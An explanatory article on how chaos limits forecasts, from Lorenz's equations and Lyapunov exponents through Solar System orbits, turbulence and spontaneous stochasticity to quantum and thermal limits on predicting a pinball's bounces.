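# Predictability horizons in chaotic systems: how far ahead any forecaster can see

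## What is chaos, and how does it limit a forecast?

A chaotic system follows fixed rules but is hard to predict far ahead, because small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the best-known example, and the orbits of the planets are another. Nobody knows the present state of such a system exactly, so every forecast starts with a small error, which grows until the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. The predictability horizon is the lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks) at which the error reaches a tolerance that the forecaster chose beforehand. It is measured in days for the weather and in tens of millions of years for the Earth's orbit.

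Mathematicians discovered this behaviour long before it had a name. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) traces it to Henri Poincaré, who studied three bodies moving under gravity in the late 1880s and saw that tiny differences at the start could produce very large ones later. Many of his contemporaries dismissed such results as curiosities. The subject took hold only in the last quarter of the twentieth century, and much of it stems from an accident at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

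### Lorenz's rerun and the three equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran a simplified weather model with 12 variables on an early computer, the Royal McBee LGP-30. To save space, he had rounded the printout to three decimal places, though the machine calculated with more digits. When he wanted a closer look at part of a run, he restarted the model from a line of these rounded numbers. An hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like those from the original run.

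Lorenz first suspected that a weak vacuum tube had made the two printouts differ, but the typed-in numbers were rounded and the model had amplified the rounding error. The printouts agreed at the beginning, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. In Lorenz's account, which Motter and Campbell reproduce, the difference doubled roughly every four days until all resemblance vanished during the second month. At that rate, ten doublings take forty days and multiply an error about a thousandfold, enough to carry it from the third decimal place to the leading digits.

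Lorenz then looked for the simplest system that would do the same thing, and published it as *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). It has three equations, cut down from a larger set that Barry Saltzman had derived for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how strongly the fluid turns over, Y measures the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants σ, r and b describe the fluid and the heating, and Lorenz set them to 10, 28 and 8/3.

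The three numbers X, Y and Z at one instant make up the state of the system. We can picture the state as a point in a three-dimensional space, called phase space, and its history as a path through that space. The equations are deterministic, meaning that they contain no randomness. Exactly one path runs through each point, so two forecasters who start from exactly the same state must get the same future.

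Lorenz started the model close to rest and advanced it in time steps of 0.01. The fluid began to turn over, settled near a steady circulation, and oscillated around it with slowly growing swings for about 1,650 steps. Then the circulation reversed, and it kept reversing at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after two or more. It never formed a repeating pattern.

Lorenz calculated that any small volume of starting points shrinks at a constant rate, to about 0.00007 of its size in one typical circuit, so every path ends up on a set with no volume, called an attractor. Lorenz's attractor looks like two merging surfaces, but he reasoned that it had to be an infinite stack of surfaces extremely close together. Errors can grow even as volumes shrink because a small ball of starting points flattens in one direction while it stretches in another, and the stretching ruins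 the forecast. The attractor also limits the error, which stops growing, or saturates, once two paths are as far apart as two states drawn at random from the attractor.

A simple argument explains the sensitive dependence on the starting state that made the rerun fail. A path confined to a bounded region must eventually come back very close to a state it has visited before. If small differences stayed small, the path would then stay close to its earlier course and repeat itself, at least approximately. Small differences must therefore grow along a path that never settles into repetition. The atmosphere shows no sign of being periodic, so Lorenz concluded that "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless the forecaster knows present conditions exactly. This applies to statistical rules as much as to physical models.

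The argument doesn't establish how far ahead the limit lies. Lorenz wrote that for the atmosphere it could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries. In the title of a 1972 talk, he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, and "butterfly effect" became the popular name for sensitive dependence. The term also has a stricter sense that doesn't apply to Lorenz's three equations. It refers to systems in which smaller errors grow faster, so the forecast horizon stays finite however small the starting error.

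### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon formula

To turn sensitive dependence into a date, one needs the speed at which errors grow. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, derives it by following a very small error ε along a path. To a good approximation the error obeys

dε/dt = M(t) ε

where M(t) is a table of numbers (a matrix) that records how the rates of change respond to small shifts in the current state. The error's growth is proportional to the error itself, as with compound interest, and that is why it is exponential. M changes as the system moves, so the growth rate changes too, but over a long path it settles to an average. The average is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest soon dominates.

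Small errors die away if the Lyapunov exponent λ is negative and grow as δe^(λt) if it is positive, where δ is the starting error. A bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. An error doubles in about 0.69 of a Lyapunov time. Researchers estimate λ by running two copies of a computer model from almost the same state and recording how fast they separate. They shrink the gap back to its original size before it saturates, then average the growth rate over many repeats.

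The horizon follows in one line. Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster will tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ, and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon depends only logarithmically on the starting error δ. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that the growth rate λ essentially sets the horizon, because the dependence on δ and Δ is so weak. Halving the growth rate would double the horizon, while halving the starting error would extend it only by the time the error takes to double.

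The logistic map, a one-line model that biologists have used for animal populations, is a convenient test case. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is unrelated to the r in Lorenz's equations. At r = 4 the map is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2 per step, so an error doubles at each step on average. Suppose the forecaster knows x to one part in a million and gives up only when the error is as large as the whole range, so that Δ = 1. Then T = ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 steps. Measuring x a million times more precisely, to one part in a trillion, extends this to about 40 steps, and another millionfold improvement extends it to about 60. Insisting on an error below 0.1 shortens the forecast by only three or four steps.

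### Why computing power cannot replace the missing digits

A close relative of the logistic map shows what happens to those steps. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the others one place to the left. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits can forecast the state, but with one fewer known digit at each step. After 20 steps, the state consists entirely of digits that nobody measured.

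The forecaster therefore loses one bit of information about the starting state at each step. This is equivalent to the logistic result, because a million is about 2²⁰. In chaotic systems with one expanding direction, the loss is λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. Where errors can grow in several directions at once, each direction adds its own share to the loss.

Boffetta and colleagues illustrate how much information it takes to follow a chaotic system by imagining a friend on Mars who wants to track one to within a tolerance Δ. The sender transmits the system's rule once, then the starting state with a small error δ, and the friend computes forward. Whenever the friend's error reaches Δ, the sender transmits a new reading. Each correction takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits, and over a long time T the total comes to λT/ln 2 bits, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A faster computer wouldn't reduce this total,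 because it would reach the point of failure sooner and then need the same correction.

In general, no program can work out the unmeasured digits from the measured ones. Boffetta and colleagues cite a theorem of Per Martin-Löf by which almost every number between 0 and 1 has binary digits with no description shorter than the digits themselves, so no pattern links the measured digits to the rest. The missing information has to come from measuring the system, and physical noise eventually limits how precise those measurements can be.

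Computing power still allows a more detailed model, and it can extract more from past observations, since a series of them usually holds information about the present state that no single measurement contains. It also reduces arithmetic error. Zeebe (2017) computed the orbits of the Solar System over 100 million years, and the most demanding run took four months and kept the relative error in energy to about 3 parts in 10 trillion. Such accurate arithmetic does not reduce the uncertainty in today's planetary positions.

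Rounding errors are less harmful than they look. Motter and Campbell describe a property called shadowing, which means that a computed path with rounding errors stays close, for a given stretch of time, to some exact path that began from a slightly different state. Both of Lorenz's printouts were therefore fair samples of how the model behaves. Even with perfect arithmetic, a forecaster would not know which of the many possible starting states was the real one.

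### The Solar System as a test case

Planetary motion, long the model of predictability, is a good test of the formula. Jacques Laskar's *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989) followed the eight main planets backwards over 200 million years and found a Lyapunov exponent of about 1 per 5 million years. No computer at the time could track every orbit over such a span, so Laskar averaged out the planets' motion along their orbits and kept the slow drift in the orbits' shape and orientation. This left some 150,000 terms and allowed time steps of 500 years. In 1992, Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom calculated the orbits directly over 100 million years and found about the same exponent, which suggests that the averaging had not produced the chaos.

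According to *Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system* (Laskar, 1996), an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. As a rule of thumb, the error grows tenfold every 10 million years (strictly, this corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years, which Laskar rounds to five). Astronomers can therefore produce good tables of planetary positions for 10 million years but hardly any for 100 million. The orbit itself changes much less than these errors suggest. Its orientation becomes indeterminate first, while its eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) changes only slowly.

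Estimates of the Lyapunov exponent λ vary. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior of the Solar System* (2015) lists Lyapunov times for the inner planets of 3 to 5 million years from numerical work and 1.4 million from an analytical calculation. With the numerical range, an initial error of one centimetre grows to the Earth–Sun distance in 90 to 150 million years. The uncertainty in λ shifts the horizon by tens of millions of years, as much as measuring the starting position several powers of ten more precisely would.

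Other bodies have quite different Lyapunov times. The table shows how much the forecast horizon grows, according to the formula, when the starting state is known a million times more precisely. The increase is always 13.8 Lyapunov times.

| System | Lyapunov time | Extra horizon from a millionfold better start |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Pluto | 20 million years | about 280 million years |
| Orbits of the inner planets | 5 million years | about 70 million years |
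| Orbit of Ceres | 28,900 years | about 400,000 years |
| Orbit of Vesta | 14,282 years | about 200,000 years |
| Tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion | 36 days | about 16 months |
| Logistic map at r = 4 | 1.4 steps | about 20 steps |

The figure for the inner planets is too high because Ceres and Vesta, two small bodies between Mars and Jupiter, make the planets' orbits harder to predict. Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011), in *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, ran two pairs of simulations. Within each pair, the starting positions differed by about 1.5 metres for the planets and 15 metres for the asteroids. The five largest asteroids in the model pulled on one another in one pair but not in the other. The Earth's eccentricity stayed predictable for nearly 70 million years without those pulls and about 60 million with them.

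Ceres and Vesta pass close to each other and to other asteroids at times that are effectively random, and each close pass slightly changes the energy of the planets. These changes add error to the calculation however well astronomers know the planets' positions today. After 10 million years, the error in the Earth's eccentricity was about ten times larger in the runs with asteroid encounters. By Laskar's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in error shortens the forecast by 10 million years, which is the difference between the two limits.

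According to Paris Observatory's *Strong chaos induced by Ceres and Vesta* (2011), tracking the two asteroids to within 1.5 millimetres instead of 15 metres would not move the 60-million-year limit on calculating the Earth's orbit. The asteroids' positions would still become completely unpredictable within 500,000 years. The team called the 60-million-year limit absolute, based on the model it had in 2011. The limit matters to geologists because they date rock layers by matching them to past changes in the Earth's orbit, and 60 million years falls just short of the end of the dinosaurs.

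### Why some days are easier to forecast than others

The Solar System also shows that the formula can greatly underestimate the horizon for a single body. Strictly speaking, the largest Lyapunov exponent of a set of connected bodies sets how fast small errors grow in all of them. With Vesta in the model, the Lyapunov time of the whole Solar System is at most 14,282 years, so the formula would give the Earth a horizon of a few hundred thousand years, while the simulations give 60 million years.

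The Lyapunov exponent describes only the growth of infinitesimally small errors. The error in Vesta's position grows quickly and then saturates, and from then on Vesta gives the planets only weak, irregular nudges. Boffetta and colleagues show the effect in a toy model that weakly couples a regular rotation to a chaotic logistic map. The error in the rotation grows exponentially until the error in the chaotic part saturates, then grows only as the square root of time. With a weak coupling, the rotation stays predictable far longer than the exponent implies. The real planets are less predictable than the toy rotation because their own slower chaos amplifies the nudges. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999) say in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems* that a positive Lyapunov exponent by itself puts no finite limit on prediction, since an error does no harm while it remains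 infinitesimal.

A second complication, which matters more from day to day, is that the exponent is an average over a long path, and the growth rate at any one moment can be far from it. In the logistic map at r = 4, an error of 0.001 at x = 0.5 shrinks to 0.000004 in the next step, whereas close to 0 or 1 an error nearly quadruples. Smith and colleagues proved that the Lorenz attractor contains regions in which every tiny error shrinks for a time. They also proved that two other textbook chaotic systems, those of Rössler and of Moore and Spiegel, have no such regions.

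The horizon therefore varies from one starting state to another. Boffetta and colleagues measured it many times in Lorenz's three equations. At the standard setting, r = 28, it averaged 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the simple formula works fairly well there. At r = 166.3, the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation about 4.4, with a long tail of starting states that stayed predictable much longer than usual. At that setting, quoting a single horizon would mislead a forecaster most of the time.

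One cannot calculate the average forecast horizon from the average rate at which errors grow. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which average one half, while the average of their inverses does not settle at 2 or any other value. They prefer to measure directly how long errors take to double from many different starting points.

### The terms forecasters use

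Weather services deal with this variation by running ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, sometimes with slightly different models as well. The spread of the forecasts is an estimate of the uncertainty. The atmosphere is probably in one of its more predictable states if the forecasts stay similar for a week. If they diverge after three days, the forecaster knows not to trust any single one.

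All the members need a starting state, and observations alone cannot provide it because instruments leave large parts of the atmosphere unmeasured. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the latest observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate at each place. The difference between this estimate and the true atmosphere is the initial-condition error, δ in the formula. Researchers produce a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather, by applying data assimilation to decades of old observations with one fixed model. Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis called ERA5.

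A forecast can also fail because of model error, which is a difference between the model's equations or learned rules and the real dynamics. To study how initial-condition error grows without model error, researchers use an identical-twin experiment. They run one model two or more times from slightly different starts, treat one run as the truth, and track how the others diverge from it. Lorenz's restart was an accidental experiment of this kind, and in 1963 he proposed such pairs of runs as the way to find out how long "very-long-range" is. But if the model amplifies small errors too slowly or too fast, the experiment gives a horizon for the model that does not hold for the atmosphere.

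Identical-twin experiments help estimate intrinsic predictability, the horizon that would remain with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. Practical predictability is the horizon that forecasters reach with the models and data they have. The difference between the two is how much further ahead forecasts could reach. A claim that weather forecasts have a limit can refer to either horizon.

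Forecasters measure practical predictability by comparing past forecasts with what happened, often using the anomaly correlation. They subtract the seasonal norm from both the forecast and the observed weather, then correlate what remains, so that simply predicting a cold January doesn't raise the score. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no skill scores about 0. By convention, a forecast is considered useful if it scores at least 0.6, so a weather model's "useful range" is usually the lead time at which its average score falls to 0.6.

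## Why could a forecast stay limited however small the starting error?

In ordinary chaos, such as that of Lorenz's three equations, a precise enough measurement would in principle allow a forecast of any length. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that forecasts of some fluids stay limited however small the starting error, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small error become, within a finite time, as different as two states drawn at random, and that time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

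Lorenz's three equations cannot produce such a limit because they describe a single overturning current, whereas the atmosphere moves at many scales. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds a few kilometres across, and the clouds contain eddies as small as about a millimetre. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz's 1972 butterfly talk was an informal account of his 1969 paper. Lorenz told the audience that errors in low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside them sooner still.

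### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

Suppose a forecaster knows every large motion exactly and is wrong only about the smallest eddies. Small eddies turn over quickly, so the forecast soon misplaces them all and the error at that scale saturates. The misplaced eddies then push slightly wrongly on eddies twice their size, until the forecast misplaces those too. The error keeps spreading to larger scales in this way until it reaches the largest motions.

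Each step takes roughly one turnover time, which is the time an eddy needs to travel its own length ℓ at its typical speed u. A theory that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 supplies the speed. Energy enters a turbulent fluid through the largest eddies and passes down to smaller ones at a constant rate ε per kilogram, until viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) turns it into heat. If the speed at an intermediate size depends only on ε and ℓ, the units allow just one combination, u ≈ (εℓ)^(1/3). The turnover time is then

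τ = ℓ/u ≈ ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of sum, which has infinitely many terms but a finite total, to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. A forecaster who knows the three largest sizes of eddy can forecast 2.0 turnover times ahead. Knowing the ten largest sizes extends this to 2.68, and knowing all the smaller sizes adds less than 0.03.

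Palmer makes the same point about computer models using invented figures. Suppose a model forecasts well for 7 days, that halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and that each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even infinitely many halvings would then extend the forecast to only 14 days.

The factor of 2.7 is rough, because a step might take half a turnover time or three. The argument still implies that the horizon is a modest multiple of T₀ and that shrinking the starting error barely changes it.

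### Why the energy spectrum matters

The total is finite only if turnover times shrink fast enough with size, which depends on how much energy the small eddies hold. The energy spectrum E(k) records this. The wavenumber k is the inverse of the length scale, so a large k means small eddies. Over a wide range of scales the spectrum often follows a power law, E(k) ∝ k^(−p), and a larger p (a steeper slope) means less energy in the small eddies. The typical speed at scale 1/k is about √(kE(k)), so the turnover time is

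τ ≈ 1/√(k³E(k)) ∝ k^(−(3−p)/2)

Kolmogorov's theory corresponds to p = 5/3, which gives the same ratio of 0.63. With a steeper spectrum, the steps shrink more slowly and the horizon lengthens. At p = 3, every step takes equally long, so the sum grows without limit.

| Slope p | Length of each step relative to the next larger scale | Total, in turnover times of the largest eddies |
|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
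| 7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 | no limit |

Lorenz reached this result by a longer route, which *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) retraces. He started from the equation for a two-dimensional fluid and derived how errors at each scale contribute to errors at the others. Once the error at one scale saturated, he treated it as a constant source of error for the remaining scales. The gaps between saturation times shrank by the ratios in the table for slopes of 5/3 and 7/3, and he extrapolated that they would stop shrinking at a slope of 3. With values chosen to suit the atmosphere, the horizon was about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

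The slope of the atmosphere's spectrum is close to 3 at large scales and flattens to about 5/3 below a few hundred kilometres. If the steep part continued down to the smallest eddies, each halving of scale would add the same extra time, much as in ordinary chaos. In the shallow part, however, each halving adds less time than the one before. As a rough count, if the slope changes at 400 kilometres, the five doublings from there to 12,800 kilometres add one equal step each, while all the smaller scales together add 2.7 steps. About two-thirds of the horizon therefore comes from the large scales.

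The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to Rotunno and Snyder (2008) in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines a two-dimensional equation with a slope of 5/3, whereas a two-dimensional flow stirred at large scales has a slope of 3. According to Leung and colleagues, Rotunno and Snyder found that the slope affects predictability much more than the type of equation does, so the objection barely weakens the result for 5/3. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reports that statistical models of turbulence also point to an intrinsic limit in three dimensions but not in two.

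The evidence conflicts when the slope is exactly 3. Leung and colleagues reran Lorenz's model at that slope and found that the steps still shrank by about 3% with each halving of scale. In five identical-twin experiments with the full two-dimensional equation, the steps shrank by about 15%. Either rate makes the horizon finite, at roughly 29 steps for 3% and 6.5 for 15%. The team could not explain why Lorenz's extrapolation failed. The dispute matters little for the atmosphere, because whether the sum converges depends only on the slope just above the viscous scales, and that slope is 5/3.

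Durran and Weyn (2016) point out that in Lorenz's model, an error of a given absolute size harmed the forecast about as much when it started in the largest motions as in the smallest. Large motions hold far more energy, so a slight error in a large weather system can do as much damage as complete ignorance of the small eddies.

### A growth rate for every size of error

The ordinary Lyapunov exponent does not capture this because it describes only infinitesimal errors. In turbulence, the smallest and fastest eddies set its value, λ ≈ √Re/T₀. Re is the Reynolds number, the flow's speed times its size divided by its viscosity, and it is large when friction has little effect on the main motions. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, Re is about a billion and T₀ is 100 seconds. A tiny error then grows by a factor of e about every 3 milliseconds. Adding 100 seconds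 to the forecast would require about 13,700 more correct decimal digits in the starting state, by the usual horizon formula.

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), gives a separate growth rate for each size of error δ. Researchers run two copies of a system from slightly different states and record the average time ⟨τ(δ)⟩ in which the gap grows from δ to rδ, where r is a fixed factor a little above 1. The exponent is

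λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩

In a system with one characteristic scale, such as Lorenz's three equations, λ(δ) equals the ordinary exponent for all small errors and falls towards zero as the error approaches the size of the attractor. Turbulence has an extra range in between:

- λ(δ) ≈ √Re/T₀ when δ is well below the speed of the smallest eddies
- λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ² when δ lies between that speed and U, the speed of the largest eddies

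The first line is ordinary chaos, and the second is the strict butterfly effect, since an error ten times smaller grows a hundred times faster. Adding up the time that an error spends at each size in the second range gives the horizon for a tolerance Δ:

T ≈ T₀(Δ² − δ²)/U²

Suppose the forecaster tolerates errors as large as U. A starting error of 10% of U gives a horizon of 0.99 T₀, and a starting error of 1% gives 0.9999 T₀. A tenfold better measurement therefore adds about 1% of a turnover time. (The formula tops out at T₀ instead of 2.7 T₀ because both calculations ignore constant factors of this order.)

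Valadão and colleagues checked these growth rates in the Sabra model, a simplified model of turbulence called a shell model. It replaces the fluid with a chain of numbers, each representing the velocity at one length scale. Each scale is half the length of the one before, and each number interacts only with its near neighbours. The model has no positions in space, but energy still cascades from large scales to small ones, and it takes little computation to run, even at Reynolds numbers far higher than full simulations can handle.

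The team ran the model at two viscosities, one a hundred times the other. Tiny errors grew faster at the lower viscosity, while larger errors followed the same 1/δ² curve in both cases. Reducing the viscosity therefore shrinks the range of error sizes that show ordinary chaos, without lengthening the horizon for the large motions. Turbulence also comes in irregular bursts, which Kolmogorov's theory ignores. The team calculated that the bursts change the growth rate of tiny errors from scaling as Re^0.5 to about Re^0.47, but do not change the 1/δ² law.

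They also tested whether an actual butterfly could matter. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer, that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because viscosity damps so small a disturbance. In the shell model, a disturbance below the viscous scale did shrink at first, sometimes by several powers of ten. It reached its minimum after about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies, then grew exponentially and regained its original size. In the deterministic equations, then, damping delays the butterfly's effect but does not cancel it. In real air, the disturbance could become too small to distinguish from the random motion of molecules before it grew back, so Pielke and colleagues may be right about the butterfly, even though the large-scale forecast fails anyway.

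### Randomness that outlasts the noise

If the 1/δ² law held down to errors of zero size, growth would become infinitely fast, and one starting state could have many futures. A pair of particles drifting in a turbulent flow is the simplest example. In Kolmogorov's theory their relative speed grows as the cube root of the distance r between them, which in suitable units gives

dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If both particles start at the same point, the equation allows them to stay together forever, with their separation r equal to 0. It also allows them to separate at once, with r = (2t/3)^(3/2), or to stay together for any length of time before separating. Lorenz's 1963 equations allow exactly one path through each point, but this equation doesn't, because r grows at a rate equal to its cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. The solution in which the particles separate at once matches a law that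 Lewis Fry Richardson found in balloon data in 1926, that the mean squared separation grows as the cube of time.

Viscosity smooths a real flow at very short distances, which restores a single solution, while noise pushes particles apart. Valadão and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on which goes to zero first. If the noise goes to zero while the viscosity stays fixed, particles that start together stay together. If the viscosity goes to zero first, the particles separate by a random amount with a definite probability distribution, even after the noise also goes to zero. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity.

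The same thing could happen to an entire flow. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, formally become the Euler equations as the Reynolds number goes to infinity. The Euler equations have no viscosity and can have many solutions from one starting state. The flow is spontaneously stochastic if runs from exactly the same state keep giving different outcomes as viscosity and noise both go to zero.

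The forecast stays limited only if the noise does not shrink too quickly as the Reynolds number rises. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) estimates the threshold at about e^(−√Re), which for a Reynolds number of a billion is a decimal point followed by some 13,700 zeros. At any finite Reynolds number, a forecaster with errors below the threshold could still predict further ahead, but the noise from the thermal motion of molecules is far above it.

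In spontaneous stochasticity, the probabilities of the outcomes are universal. They do not depend on the noise that set off the randomness, so a forecaster can predict them even when the individual outcome is unpredictable. Ordinary chaos also produces universal statistics, but strictly only after infinite time. Bandak and colleagues looked for universal statistics at finite times in the Sabra model. They started many runs from one fixed state, added two different kinds of noise, and raised the Reynolds number almost a hundredfold. The distribution of velocities at a given scale settled on the same curve for both kinds of noise, and the curve kept a definite width. A second starting state also led to a stable spread of outcomes, whereas control runs without noise gave a single outcome. Except at the smallest scales, each scale became random after about 3.4 of its own turnover times, fairly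 close to the 2.7 given by the simple sum.

Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*, ran 1,024 noisy copies of the Sabra model from each of 256 starting states. Uncertainty reached the largest scale within one turnover time. They then replaced the small scales with a fixed rule, as many practical models of turbulence do. When they disturbed only the starting state of this reduced model, the runs spread apart much later. Adding random forcing near the cut-off restored most of the correct timing. An identical-twin experiment with a coarse deterministic model can therefore make a fluid look more predictable than it is.

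### How much of this is proved

Mathematicians have proved spontaneous stochasticity for particles in the Kraichnan model, which replaces the turbulent flow with a random velocity field of similar roughness. *Beyond chaos*, a review by Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), reports that they have also proved it for the full state of several toy systems. For fluids themselves, they have proved only a necessary condition. A flow can stay random in the limit only if the Euler equations have more than one solution from the same starting state, and mathematicians have shown that they do for some rough starting states.

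In two dimensions, a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations seems to contradict Lorenz. Work by Olga Ladyzhenskaya implies that the error after any given time is at most a fixed multiple of the starting error, so a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at the size of the multiple. For slopes below 3, it grows exponentially as a model includes finer eddies, and it stops growing only when the model resolves the scales that viscosity smooths. Weather models fall short of those scales by at least seven or eight powers of ten, so no forecaster could resolve enough detail to benefit from the unlimited prediction that the equations allow.

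Most of the evidence for spontaneous stochasticity in whole flows comes from simulations. Besides the shell models, Eyink and Goldenfeld list simulations of two streams sliding past each other and of a heavy fluid lying on a lighter one, where the outcome stays random as the disturbances shrink. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) kept the three-dimensional equations but included only a sparse set of wavenumbers. The outcome stayed random both when they started from a rough state and after a smooth solution had broken down. Full simulations that include molecular noise reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500, compared with about 200 million in the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Laboratory experiments can reach much higher values, but their results remain inconclusive because it is very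 difficult to track enough particles that start close together.

Spontaneous stochasticity is a conjecture for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025) develops a theory of why the statistics are universal in the shell model, but says the idea's validity for the full equations with noise is "poorly understood". Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the finite horizon was a rigorous property of the equations. He linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations always have smooth, unique solutions. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) describes a way for uniqueness to fail, in which the same smooth state has one continuation that blows up instantaneously and another that is well-behaved. This does not show that ordinary turbulence stays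 random as viscosity and noise vanish.

Forecasters can use the idea before it is proved. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues from simplified atmospheric models and operational forecasts that the strict effect exists "in an asymptotic sense". This means that it holds for starting errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the eddies that viscosity damps. The effect is also intermittent, and an ensemble forecast can show in advance when it is likely to matter.

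## What physical noise makes a perfect starting measurement impossible?

No measurement can capture the exact starting state of a system. Heat keeps molecules moving at random, quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and speed of a particle, and distant objects exert forces too weak to measure. These disturbances are tiny, so their effect on a forecast depends on how fast the system amplifies them.

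### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, analyses an idealised pinball machine. A ball rolls without friction on a flat board and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm. The ball never slows down, so simple geometry determines its path.

Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the edge faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. When the balls reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

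d′ = (2L/R) d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. With a launcher a thousand times less precise, the error would reach this size only about four bounces sooner.

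Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can locate a pinball, but for an object that heavy the limit is far smaller than an atom. AI Impacts instead puts the limit at the width of an atom, and concludes from this that nobody could predict the ball beyond 12 bounces.

### How small the quantum error can be

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate the limit for colliding balls of mass m and speed v that travel a distance l between collisions. If a forecaster knows a ball's sideways position to within a, its sideways speed is uncertain by at least ħ/(2ma), where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The ball drifts at this unknown speed until the next collision. For two balls approaching each other, the uncertainty in how far off-centre they collide is

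Δb = √2 (a + ħl/(2amv))

Reducing a makes the first term smaller but the second larger. The total is smallest when a = √(ħl/(2mv)), and measuring the position more precisely than that makes the forecast worse.

For an 80-gram pinball moving at 1 metre per second, the smallest error the uncertainty principle allows at the next disk is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of an atom's width. This error grows fivefold per bounce, so it reaches the size of a disk after about 22 bounces. At room temperature, random thermal motion also gives the whole ball an unknown speed of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, which shifts it by a tenth of an atom's width on the way to the next disk. Unless the forecaster can measure that motion, the forecast fails after about 13 bounces. Heat and engineering, rather than the uncertainty principle, therefore make the figure of 12 bounces realistic.

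Albrecht and Phillips applied their formula to four systems:

| System | Smallest quantum error (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions until the error equals the object's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5-fold | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70-fold | 8 |
| Water molecules at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5-fold | less than 1 |
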